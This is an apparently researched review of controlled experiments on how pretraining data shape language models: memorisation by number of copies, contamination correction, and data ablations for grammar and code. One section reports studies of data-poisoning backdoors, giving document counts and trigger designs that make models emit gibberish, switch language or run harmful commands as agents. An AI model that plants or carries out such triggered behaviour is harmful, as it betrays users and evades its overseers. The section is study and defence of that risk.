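The diagonal contains the intended effects. The 5 in the third row indicates that the poisoning experiment would also raise the chemistry score, so the poisoning and chemistry experiments should not share a run. The last row shows whether the effects change when all the data are present.

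The researchers first checked whether the test could detect interference by applying it to ten standard benchmarks, where they expected some. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points. Training on all ten benchmarks together also raised scores more, on average, than training on each one alone. The researchers then tested nine of their own experiments, leaving out verbatim completion because a short probe can't imitate it. No experiment significantly affected another's outcome.

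They got similar results from a checkpoint ten times further into training and from OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Changing only 0.1% of the tokens produced the same pattern with weaker effects, and changing 5% slightly increased the loss on ordinary text. The pattern for the benchmarks also stayed much the same when the probes lasted 50 or 500 steps.

### What the test can miss

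To measure normal variation, the researchers continued training on unmodified data for 2,000 steps and measured every outcome 20 times. They counted an effect as significant only if it exceeded the gap between the highest and lowest scores. This test reduces false alarms but can miss small interference between experiments. In the larger models, the mathematics score varied by around 1 percentage point without any intervention. Interference of that size would be harmless next to the 45-point effect of the mathematics data on the smaller model, but it would matter a great deal in an experiment with an expected effect of 1 point, such as contamination with four copies.

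A 100-step probe also can't reveal effects that take much longer to develop. In Allen-Zhu and Li's synthetic experiments, adding varied biographies of some people greatly improved a model's answers about others, because it changed how the model stored facts. An intervention in a shared run could likewise take tens of thousands of steps to change how the model learns another experiment's data. Starting the test from a late checkpoint would not help if the important change happens early in training.

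When researchers measure interference also matters. *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* (2026) examines interference between related concepts in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. In the first version of the experiment, the model gave the right answers an average probability of 85% to 87%, however similar the concepts it had learned together, so the task was too easy to show a difference. With more closely related groups, similar concepts did interfere, mostly by slowing learning. The gap appeared early, peaked midway and narrowed as the model neared its best performance, so a single measurement at the end could have missed most of it.

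Interactions among several experiments are another weak point. Two interventions might each have no effect on a third outcome alone but a large effect together. The final row of the matrix could show such an interaction but not which combination caused it, and a positive and a negative interaction could cancel out. That row also comes from a probe in which about 10% of the tokens were changed data, compared with 1.8% in the real run, so an interaction in the probe might not occur in the real run.

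Even independent experiments are subject to the same random variation when they share a run. An unusual seed could influence all ten results, so putting ten experiments in one run is not a substitute for repeating any of them. Bordt and Pawelczyk recommend their approach for outcomes that respond strongly to small changes in the data, and advise caution when two experiments target similar behaviour. A change to a large part of the corpus is poorly suited to a shared run because it could alter the results of every other experiment.

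### Finding a control group inside one run

A single run can also contain its own control group. Researchers compare documents that the model trained on with similar ones that it did not, rather than comparing two models. König and colleagues point out that this works only for outcomes that can be measured separately for each document, such as how well the model predicts it. The whole model's average accuracy, for instance, has nothing to be compared with in the same run.

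The most reliable way to fit many experiments into one training run is to choose at random which texts go into the training data. Suppose a team writes 100 unusual sentences and flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it. After training, someone who hasn't seen the coin flips uses the model's loss on each sentence to guess whether it was included. If training left no trace, each guess would have a 50% chance of being right, and the probability of 65 or more correct guesses would be about 0.2%. The team can calculate this without training a second model.

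The main assumption is that the assignment is random. To interpret the difference between the groups as the full effect of training on a text, the team must also assume that inserting one text doesn't affect the outcome for another. This second assumption often fails because all the texts change the same parameters. The gain on held-out papers in Banaei and colleagues' experiment is an example.

**Difference-in-differences.** Usually nobody randomised the data in advance, and the training text may differ from the text held out. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, dealt with this by comparing changes over time. They measured how much a model's predictions of a training batch improved after it trained on that batch, then subtracted the improvement on held-out text over the same period:

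effect = (batch after − batch before) − (held-out text after − held-out text before)

In an invented example, the average log-probability per token rises from −2.50 to −2.35 on the batch and from −2.40 to −2.30 on the held-out text. The improvements are 0.15 and 0.10 nats, so the estimated effect is 0.05 nats. The batch was harder to predict from the start, so comparing only the final scores would wrongly suggest that training on the batch had made the model worse at predicting it.

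The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that if the model had not trained on the batch, the batch's score would have improved as much as the held-out text's score. This could fail if one group contains more of a kind of text that the model is learning quickly. The method also assumes that a batch has no effect before the model trains on it. Earlier copies of the same text would break this assumption, so Lesci and colleagues reduced the risk by using models trained on a deduplicated corpus and analysing mainly the first pass through it.

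The researchers applied the method to Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, using 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 held-out ones. Because the public checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, they treated all the batches between two checkpoints as one group. Memorisation was stronger and lasted longer in larger models, and in the smallest model, memorisation of a group was undetectable by the next checkpoint. At the end of the first pass through the training data, memorisation was strongest for the most recent groups and undetectable for many earlier ones. Using a separate control run for each group would have required 95 extra runs per model.

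**A vocabulary cut-off.** In *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model predicts a word better when the word has its own token. If "hello" is in the vocabulary, the model processes it as one token, and otherwise perhaps as "he" and "llo". Simply comparing words inside and outside the vocabulary would be misleading, because common words are more likely to get their own tokens and are easier to predict anyway.

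Common methods for building a vocabulary add one piece of text at a time, in order of usefulness, and stop at a size chosen in advance, such as 32,000. The last few pieces to make the cut should be very similar to the first few that miss it. The researchers therefore looked for a sudden jump in predictability at the cut-off, a method known as regression discontinuity. They fitted a model of the form

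log-probability = smooth trend with rank + *ψ* × (1 if in the vocabulary, 0 if not)

where *ψ* is the size of the jump. The key assumption is that nothing else relevant changes abruptly at the cut-off.

In a model with 57 million parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary, pieces of text just inside the cut-off had an average log-probability of −7.72, compared with −10.60 for those just outside it. This difference of 2.88 nats means that a piece of text was about 17 times as probable when it had its own token. In a model with 850 million parameters, the effect was about 1 nat, or a factor of 2.7. The estimates were unstable when the researchers used fewer than 500 pieces around the cut-off, but stable with at least 1,000 on each side. Strictly, the result applies only to pieces near the cut-off, although the trend on either side was almost flat. Interference is also possible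 here, because giving "hello" its own token means that "he" and "llo" appear less often as separate tokens, which could change how well the model predicts other words that contain them.

All three designs estimate averages over many texts, and the effect of any one text could differ greatly from the average. Influence functions are meant to estimate how a model would change if a single document had slightly less weight in training. The calculation assumes that the loss has a simple bowl shape and that training has reached the bottom of it. Neither is true of large language models, and König and colleagues conclude that the approximation fails for them.

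## How many exposures does a model need to learn a text, a fact or a backdoor?

A single exposure to a text can affect a language model, but the effect is usually too small to detect by testing one text. A model may need to see dozens of copies of a passage before it can recite it. The number depends on what counts as learning, how large the model and the corpus are, and when in training the copies appear.

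### From 0 to 256 copies

Researchers at the University of Southern California and the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems built the Hubble models to measure how memorisation depends on how often a text appears in the training data. Their paper, *Hubble*, appeared at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026. The eight main models cover every combination of two model sizes (1 billion and 8 billion parameters), two corpus sizes (100 billion and 500 billion tokens) and two versions of the data. The standard version is a filtered web corpus. The other version adds book passages, Wikipedia articles, biographies, chat logs and test questions to that corpus.

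The team randomly assigned each added text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. To keep these counts accurate, they first deleted 7,540 web documents that matched an added text. To insert a copy, they picked a training sequence, spliced the text between two of its documents, and trimmed the sequence back to its original length. They never split an inserted text, and they put at most one in each sequence. The copies totalled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one.

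The texts with zero copies serve as a control group for each model. The table shows how often the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens had a lower loss on a text in its training data than on an unseen text of the same kind. Guessing would give 50%.

| Copies | Passages from little-read books | Invented biographies | MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 54% | 53% |
| 4 | 56% | 65% | 63% |
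| 16 | 73% | 90% | 86% |
| 64 | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| 256 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The number of exposures needed also depends on how learning is measured. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage had a detectable effect on the loss, but a test of word-for-word recitation detected nothing below 16 copies. On three sets of test questions, accuracy rose after a single copy. But this learning was narrow. On WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns and blanks refer to, the models did worse on questions they had read in a different format than on questions they had never read.

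The number of exposures a model needs to learn a fact depends on how the fact is prompted. Each invented biography gives details such as a person's birthplace, university and email address. After 16 copies, the same model identified a missing detail almost perfectly if the prompt contained the rest of the biography, but did much worse if it contained only the name. Allen-Zhu and Li had found the same gap in small models between memorising a biography and connecting its details to the person.

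*Hubble* also trained models on reworded biographies instead of exact copies. After many exposures, the larger of these models answered name-only questions better than the model trained on exact copies. However, a model trained on paraphrases of MMLU test questions failed to answer the originals. Teaching a fact can take far more text than 256 biographies. In Bordt and Pawelczyk's feedback experiment, 6.5 million tokens about each invented subject produced only 25% correct answers.

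### Corpus size and timing

With the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised less after training on 500 billion tokens than after training on 100 billion, on nearly every test. The researchers call this dilution and recommend larger corpora as a protection against memorising sensitive text. However, the larger corpus also spreads the copies further apart and adds more training after the last one. Sixteen copies are about 31 billion tokens apart on average in the larger corpus, compared with 6 billion in the smaller one. The comparison therefore can't show whether the model memorised less because the copies were a smaller share of the data, because they were further apart or because more training followed them.

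To study timing, the team trained six more 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, confining the copies in each to one half or one quarter of the run. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorised the texts. Earlier checkpoints show that models can learn such texts and then forget them. When the copies came in the last quarter, the model memorised more than when they were spread over the whole run. This could be partly because the copies were four times closer together, but spacing can't explain the difference between the first and last quarters, because it was the same in both.

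Larger models need fewer copies. After training on 500 billion tokens, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised more than the 1-billion-parameter model on every task when both were trained on the same number of copies.

All these results come from runs with many kinds of inserted text, but there was little sign that the kinds interfered with one another. Some 1-billion-parameter models were trained with only the copyright-related texts, only the personal information or only the test questions. Each behaved like the model with all the inserted text when tested on its own kind, so interference between the three kinds is unlikely to explain the main findings. The check does not cover interference between texts of the same kind, such as two biographies, or interference in the larger model.

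### What one exposure leaves behind

A model trained on a text once may have learned something from it even if its loss on that text looks ordinary. Banaei and colleagues could measure this because they had a control model and had paired each inserted document with a held-out one. The 7,814 inserted documents replaced 0.135% of OLMo 2's midtraining tokens.

Their main result comes from 4,832 pairs of research papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The team had searched the earlier training data and found no overlap of 40 words or more with these documents. One exposure raised the average log-probability by 0.0221 nats per token, which makes a typical token about 2% more probable. In 85.4% of pairs, the inserted document gained more than its partner. After the researchers put both models through the official post-training recipe, 89% of the average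 effect remained.

### Why a clear average does not settle a single case

An average can be very precise even when the individual results vary a lot. The differences within pairs had a standard deviation of 0.0309 nats, larger than the effect itself. The uncertainty of an average over *n* pairs is

standard error = 0.0309 / √*n*

With 4,832 pairs, the standard error is 0.0004, about a fiftieth of the effect. With 13 pairs, it is 0.0086. The effect is 2.6 times that size, which gives an 80% chance of detecting it. With one pair, the standard error is larger than the effect.

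The 85.4% figure applies only when someone has two closely matched documents and knows that the model read exactly one of them. A writer who suspects that a developer used a particular article has no such pair, and needs a threshold that separates read documents from unread ones in general and rarely flags an unread one. With the exact control model for comparison, a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unread documents caught only 3.8% of the documents that the model had read. A score that allowed for the noise in each document caught 8.8%.

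A flagged document probably wasn't in the training data if few of the candidates were. If 200 of 100,000 candidates were in the training data, the first threshold would flag about 8 of them and 998 others, so less than 1% of the flags would be correct. If half of the candidates had been in the training data, 79% of the flags would be correct.

One reason for the variation is that the inserted documents also changed the model's predictions for documents it had not read, some much more than others. A high score can therefore mean that the model read similar text rather than the document itself. Inserting a single text, as Speck and Shepard did, would avoid this, but someone investigating a real model cannot do so. Detection also depended on the kind of document. With a separate threshold for each source, the researchers detected 52% of StackExchange posts but only about 6% of research papers.

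Most outsiders also lack a good control model. When Banaei and colleagues used only the loss of the model under investigation, a document from the training data ranked above one outside it just 52% of the time. The figures for one copy in the Hubble models are similar, so they don't show that one copy leaves no trace.

A developer's use of a whole collection is much easier to detect, but only by comparison with documents of the same kind that the model wasn't trained on. One experiment instead compared sets of 13 research papers with StackExchange posts, none of which were in either model's training data. In more than 99.9% of trials, the comparison wrongly indicated that the model had been trained on the papers, because it had improved on research papers in general.

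Repetition makes individual documents easier to identify. For research papers, the average effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies:

| Copies | Average effect, nats per token | Papers caught with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.040 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.080 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.159 | 79% |

At 32 copies the effect was 0.73 nats, enough to double the probability of a typical token. The detection rates for repeated papers are rough estimates, because there were only about 100 pairs for each number of copies.

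### When copies are not identical exposures

The number of copies also gives little information about how each copy is presented to the model. Ordinary training presents text from left to right. Fill-in-the-middle training cuts a document into three parts and moves the middle to the end, so the model learns to fill a gap using the text on both sides. Developers use this method for programming assistants, among other things.

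von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, trained two 3-billion-parameter models on about 103 billion tokens, one in each way. The corpus was about 95% web text and 5% book excerpts, which appeared between 1 and 128 times. In the fill-in-the-middle corpus, every book excerpt and half of the web documents had the rearranged format, and each copy of an excerpt had different cuts. The two models scored almost the same on eight general tests.

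The researchers then gave both models 100 tokens from a book and calculated the probability of the next 32. They counted a passage as extractable if the model gave the exact continuation a probability of at least 0.1%. The ordinary model had 3,279 extractable passages and the fill-in-the-middle model had 2,230, or roughly 1% and 0.7% of those tested. The fill-in-the-middle model scored slightly higher on looser measures, such as how much its own continuation overlapped with the original.

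As the number of copies increased, extraction from the ordinary model rose quickly and then levelled off. Extraction from the fill-in-the-middle model rose more slowly but almost linearly, and was higher by 128 copies. The fill-in-the-middle model needed more copies to overtake the ordinary one on longer passages. The researchers suggest that identical copies strengthen one continuation, whereas differently cut copies spread the learning over many partial ones. They could not check this explanation directly because they did not track which cuts had covered each tested passage.

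The order of the text still mattered when they tested the second model in its own format. Replacing the text before the gap with an unrelated passage nearly eliminated recall, while replacing the text after the gap reduced recall much less.

### How many documents create a backdoor?

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in the prompt. An attacker could try to create one by publishing text that developers later collect for training. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the corpus, which would make a large model very hard to attack.

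Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) by training models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smallest sizes also on half and double that amount. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, placed at random, that were meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. They trained 72 models in total, with three seeds for every combination.

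Models did not learn the backdoor from 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size. They made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The team measured gibberish by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. They counted a rise of 50 as a success, and every successful attack raised perplexity by more than 200.

They got similar results with a second behaviour, switching from English to German. For this, they continued pretraining from a checkpoint midway through Pythia's training. The share of poisoned examples ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had read. The model needed more of them when each batch contained a higher share, perhaps because the number of training updates also matters. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

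Both behaviours were simple, and the researchers chose them partly because they could be measured without post-training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied a more complex behaviour that had to survive post-training. They turned their models into agents that run commands on a computer, and tested whether a trigger would make them run a harmful command. The attack counted as successful on a prompt if the model ran the harmful command in at least one of 32 attempts. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack never succeeded in models of 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion or 4 billion parameters. The table gives results for larger doses with a rare trigger.

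| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Share of tokens | Successful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |

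Each row is a single run, and neither the number of documents nor their share predicts the outcome well. Chance probably explains much of the irregularity, since three seeds of the 4-billion-parameter model gave results from 3.8% to 20.0% at the highest dose.

The documents in this study were also much shorter, about 200 tokens each compared with 1,680. 2,500 of them therefore contain roughly as many tokens as the 250 that had worked before, but they had almost no effect. The 250-document figure applies to a simple behaviour before post-training and is not a general threshold.

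Later fine-tuning experiments give conflicting evidence on whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters. In 161 runs with a 4-billion-parameter model, *SilentCall* (2026) found that no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data. Backdoors commonly took hold from about 1,000. But in *Phantom Transfer* (2026) the share mattered, since 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 had the same effect as 4,000 among 10,000.

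### Does the number of exposures matter, or their share?

*Hubble* and Souly and colleagues seem to contradict each other, since the same number of copies did less in a larger corpus in one study and about as much in the other. A simple formula helps to compare them. Suppose that the number of exposures a model needs grows with the size of the corpus like this:

number needed ∝ (corpus size)^β

β is 0 if only the number of exposures matters and 1 if only their share of the corpus matters. In the poisoning study, the number needed was between 100 and 250 for every model, so it varied by less than a factor of 2.5, while the corpus for the 13-billion-parameter model was about 22 times as large as the standard corpus for the smallest one. If the formula holds, β was below about 0.3. The *Hubble* result implies only that β is greater than 0 for memorising text, so a value between 0 and about 0.3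 could fit both results.

Model size probably explains part of the difference. Souly and colleagues increased model size and corpus size together, and larger models learn more from each exposure, which could offset the dilution. The Hubble comparison kept model size fixed. Souly and colleagues also ran a comparison at fixed model size, but they varied the corpus only fourfold. Their doses of 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents are too far apart to rule out substantial dilution over that range, and β could have been as high as about 0.66. But the rise in perplexity was also similar across those corpora, which suggests that dilution was weaker than that.

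The choice of measure also affects whether dilution is visible. Dilution is easiest to see when a text is only partly memorised. When texts were repeated 64 or more times, even the Hubble model trained on the larger corpus had a lower loss on almost all of them than on unseen texts, so this measure was too close to its maximum to show dilution. The backdoor dose of 250 documents is close to the Hubble experiment's maximum of 256 copies, and a backdoor that already works very well could likewise hide a modest effect of corpus size.

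The tasks also differ, since all 250 poisoned documents teach the same short rule, while memorising a book passage requires learning a long, specific sequence. Varied examples can help a model learn a rule, but copies of one passage provide no such variety.

A rare trigger may also protect a backdoor from dilution. Ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to change the model's response to the trigger. If the unwanted behaviour is a general tendency, any clean example can weaken it. This might explain why the share of poisoned examples mattered in *Phantom Transfer*, which measured how often a model mentioned a chosen subject. Clean data can even help a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a model fine-tuned only on poisoned examples did not learn the behaviour. It did learn it when the researchers added clean examples without the trigger, presumably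 because the contrast showed when the behaviour applied.

The evidence for the role of rarity is weak, though. Clean training did erode the language-switching backdoor. When Hu and colleagues used a trigger that occurs naturally in some users' requests, the attack on their largest model succeeded on 92.7% of prompts, compared with an average of 10.5% for the rare trigger. But this comparison doesn't isolate rarity, because the prompts also differed. The natural trigger appeared in requests to set up software, where the harmful command would look less out of place.

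Model size and the choice of measure are the best-supported explanations, but no experiment has varied all these factors together. A direct test would be to train models of one size on corpora of several sizes, insert both book passages and backdoor examples in closely spaced numbers, and measure both outcomes on a continuous scale.

### Correcting contaminated test scores

Knowing how many copies of a test question a model has read can also help to correct its test score. If the training data contained some of the test questions, the score is too high, and finding those questions does not show what the model would have scored if it had not read them. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers insert some test questions into the training data, each a known, randomly chosen number of times. Developers can then use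 these questions to measure how the model's token probabilities differ between questions it has read and questions it has not.

The developer then estimates two probabilities for every question in the test: *m*, that it was in the training data, and *c*, that the model would have answered correctly if it had not been. A second language model's answers provide the estimate of *c*, because they indicate how hard the question is. The corrected score is

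average over questions of [*m* × *c* + (1 − *m*) × *y*]

where *y* is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if not. For example, if the model answers a question correctly, but *m* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.4, the question contributes 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.52 to the average instead of 1.

The researchers tested the correction on the 8-billion-parameter Hubble models trained on 500 billion tokens, using simulated tests of 500 questions, 30% of them contaminated. The standard model had not read the inserted questions, so the correction should recover its score. The table gives the typical error for MMLU in percentage points and includes a simpler method that only gives less weight to questions the model has probably read.

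| Contaminated questions | No correction | Less weight to likely copies | Full correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 1 copy | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Random, 16 copies | 6.4 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Random, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| Easy, 64 or 256 copies | 0.5 | 7.5 | 11.2 |
| Medium, 64 or 256 copies | 10.3 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Hard, 64 or 256 copies | 29.2 | 22.3 | 15.4 |

The full correction works very well when contamination is heavy and random. When only easy questions have leaked, it makes the score less accurate, because the model would have answered most of them correctly anyway. When only hard questions have leaked, it removes about half of the error. A developer who doesn't know which questions leaked can't tell which of these cases applies.

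About ten inserted items were enough to calibrate *m* for the simpler method, though estimating *c* took several hundred. The items don't have to come from the test itself. With heavy random contamination, a version of the simpler method calibrated on Wikipedia passages had an error of 5.5 points on MMLU, compared with 4.7 when calibrated on MMLU questions. All these results are for exact copies, but real contamination also includes paraphrases.

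Without known insertions, an auditor needs another comparison. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares a model's accuracy on original questions with its accuracy on paraphrases. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, even clean models scored about 21 percentage points higher on the originals, because paraphrasing had made the questions harder. The audit avoided false alarms only by subtracting the gap measured for a clean base model. Random insertion doesn't need this adjustment, because the inserted and held-out questions differ only by chance.

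## Which training data produce which skills?

Skills are harder to trace to particular documents than facts are. Researchers can find and delete the documents that mention both France and Paris, but no short list of documents teaches a model grammar or arithmetic, and text on an unrelated subject may help. Even when added data clearly raise a test score, it may be hard to tell why. The data may teach the skill itself, or they may only help the model learn it sooner from the rest of the corpus, in which case a model trained without them could catch up with more training. They may also teach the wording and layout of the test, in which case rephrasing the questions would shrink the gain.

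### Deleting a grammatical construction

The earliest experiments on this question used filtered corpus training, the method Jumelet and colleagues used to study words like "any". Researchers delete every example of a construction from the training data, then test whether the model can still judge that construction. If it can, it must have relied on other sentences, which linguists call indirect evidence.

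Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied phrases like "a beautiful five days", which are odd because "a" doesn't normally go with a plural noun. They deleted all 2,448 examples they could find in a corpus of about 100 million words, and repeated other sentences to keep the amount of text the same. A test item counted as correct only if the model preferred the proper phrase to four faulty versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days", so guessing would score 6.25%. To make sure that differences in word frequency did not decide the result, they scored each phrase as

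score = (1 / number of tokens) × log(probability from the model / probability from word frequencies alone)

Models trained on the full corpus got about 70% of the items right, and models trained without the construction got 47%.

This inference fails if the search missed some examples. In a final hand-checked sample, the search caught 17 of 18 examples, and the one it missed apparently contained a typing error. To be safe, Misra and Mahowald supposed that they had missed 300. They took the full corpus, rearranged 300 of the real examples into a word order that English doesn't allow, and trained new models. The 300 examples made almost no difference to how well the models learned the impossible order, so 300 missed examples of the real construction probably could not explain a score of 47%. The comparison isn't exact, because the rest of English helps models learn the real construction but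 not the impossible one.

Another of their results doesn't depend on this check. They replaced every example they had found of the real word order with an impossible one, in which "a" comes just before the noun, and trained some models on the changed corpus. These models scored 37% on the impossible order after reading it thousands of times, while other models scored 47% on the real order without training on it.

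The help seems to come from more common phrases, such as "a few days" and "five miles is a long way", that also treat a plural quantity as a single thing. When the researchers deleted these as well, the probability the models assigned to the unseen phrases fell by about 36.5% on average. Deleting many more sentences at random had a smaller effect. Deleting phrases like "the beautiful five days", which look more like the construction, had almost no effect.

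*Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) applies the same approach to other constructions and reports that deletion had little effect on grammatical judgements. For *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026), researchers tried to miss fewer examples by using filters broad enough to delete some harmless sentences too, then inspecting a random sample of the remaining text by hand.

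These experiments show that indirect evidence exists, but only Misra and Mahowald's shows what it consists of, and they had to guess the candidates in advance. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) searched for it automatically, using influence functions to rank the sentences of a Wikipedia corpus by their estimated effect on a model's judgements of 15 constructions. To test the ranking for each construction, they deleted the 60,000 most influential sentences that their filter had not flagged as examples of it, about 2.5% of the corpus, and trained a 67-million-parameter model from scratch on the rest.

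Deleting the influential sentences reduced accuracy more than deleting 60,000 random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. This held for all 15 constructions and all five sets of initial weights, and the extra drop ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Many of the influential sentences shared part of the construction's structure. For example, one test measured whether the model could match "themselves" to the right noun when a relative clause came in between. One sentence that influenced the result was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has the pronoun but no relative clause.

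Some of the drop in scores may reflect the test's templates more than a loss of grammatical knowledge. The researchers used separate sentences to select the influential text and to measure the effect of deleting it, but both sets came from the same templates. The largest drops were mostly on constructions that the full models had barely learned, where a shift in preference for certain templates could easily change the score. The researchers also did not check by hand how many genuine examples the filters had missed.

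A larger study suggests that indirect evidence is not always enough. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without each of four constructions. At the two largest corpus sizes, removing the construction reduced accuracy to about chance or below for three of the four. One of these was the use of words like "anymore", which usually need a negation ("I'm not playing anymore"). With 5.6 billion tokens, the model trained on the full corpus scored 86% on this construction and the model trained without it scored 54%, where guessing would score 50%. The researchers trained only one model per condition. They also chose constructions that they expected to depend on specific examples, so their results are compatible with the earlier ones. Models can work out some constructions from related sentences but need direct examples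 of others.

A model can learn the form of a construction without learning its meaning. In "she can't walk, let alone run", the second verb must describe the harder activity. According to *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025), models trained on about 100 million words were sensitive to the form of such sentences but scored 4.9% on a test of their meaning. OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.1 scored 94%.

### Does code teach anything besides programming?

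Developers include code in training data partly because they hope it improves reasoning in general. Comparing published models is a poor test of this. For example, Meta made Code Llama by training Llama 2 further on code, so the two models differ in both the amount and the content of their training.

A controlled experiment also has to settle what happens to the ordinary text. If code replaces some of it, a lower score may be due to the missing text. If code comes on top of it, a higher score may be due to the longer training. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, did both. They trained models with 374 million parameters, using five seeds for each mixture. In one setting, the total stayed at 132 billion tokens while the share of code rose from 0% to 90%. In the other, every model got 132 billion tokens of text, and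 the total grew with the share of code *m*:

total tokens = 132 billion / (1 − *m*)

At 50% code, the training data total 264 billion tokens. The experiment also included models trained on the same larger totals of text alone, to separate the effect of code from the effect of longer training.

| Task | Code replaces text | Code added to text |
|---|---|---|
| Translating sentences into a formal notation | Better | Better, and at least as good as extra text |
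| Multiple-choice arithmetic | Better up to 40–50% code, then declining | Slightly better |
| Turning active sentences into passive ones | Worse | Worse, and below extra text |
| General knowledge, implied meanings, common parts of words, reasoning about fantasy stories | Worse | Worse |

The losses in the last column are the most informative because those models trained on as much text as the model without code, so missing text can't explain the losses. Petty and colleagues suggest that the cause is the falling share of language in the training data.

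Some of the gains on formal notation could come from the format of the test. The researchers fine-tuned each model on examples of the task, then tested it on new combinations, such as a familiar phrase in an unfamiliar position. On the harder items in the simpler of two notations, the trend lines rise by 15 to 17 percentage points between no code and all code. Code and the notation both need matching brackets, so the models might only have learned to write well-formed answers. But in most conditions, code hardly changed the share of answers with balanced brackets. The exception was those harder items when code was added to the text, where the share rose by about 5 points along the trend line. Format could explain some of the 17-point gain there, but probably not most of it.

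Across a broad set of multiple-choice tasks, replacing text with code increased the spread of results (p = 0.0002), but the average gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.10), so whether code helps depends on the task. An earlier study, *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024), also kept the total amount of data fixed and used models of up to about 2.8 billion parameters. Petty and colleagues report that it likewise found that more code reduced world knowledge, and that performance on language tasks fell once code exceeded a quarter of the data.

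### Shortcuts on the way to a skill

A test at the end of training may not show how a skill developed. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, tested checkpoints throughout training on questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Their corpus mentions France about three times as often as Brazil, so a model that picks the country mentioned more often gets this question wrong. It would still do fairly well overall, because larger countries tend to be mentioned more.

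The researchers trained models with 163 million parameters on 1.1 billion tokens, using three seeds for each condition. (An earlier abstract gives the size as 124 million.) Models this small did not learn the comparison from natural text alone, so some of the tokens came from generated sentences that state which of two countries is larger. At each checkpoint, the researchers fitted an equation to the model's choices:

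log-odds of choosing the first country = *b*₀ + *b*₁ log(mentions₁/mentions₂) + *b*₂ log(area₁/area₂)

They asked about every pair in both orders, so *b*₀ reflects a preference for whichever country comes first or last in the question. They then removed each term in turn. The term whose removal worsened the equation's predictions most indicated what the model mainly relied on.

| Share of comparison sentences | What the model relied on |
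|---|---|
| 0% or 0.01% | Frequency, then position until the end of training |
| 0.1% | Frequency, then position, then area from about step 2,500 |
| 1% | Frequency, then area within the first 1,000 steps |

The frequency phase was almost the same in every condition, peaking at step 200 and fading by step 1,000. To find the cause, the researchers selected natural text that mentions every country about equally often. The phase became much weaker. It nearly vanished when the generated sentences also mentioned every country equally often, and the model learned the right answers soonest in that condition. According to the study's ICML 2026 abstract, the phase disappears, which slightly overstates the result in the full paper. Selecting text this way also changes its subject matter, for instance by dropping many documents about American politics, and the researchers did not control for that.

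It is less clear what the comparison sentences taught. They had the same wording as the test and covered the same countries, so a model could learn the answers, the idea of comparing areas and the question format all at once. An additional experiment held out a fifth of the pairs, but the main results come from models that could have memorised the comparisons. A control could use the same sentences with the answers shuffled, which would teach only the format. The same doubt applies to the mathematics problems that made up 0.09% of the data in Bordt and Pawelczyk's shared run, since the test problems were new but came from the same generator.

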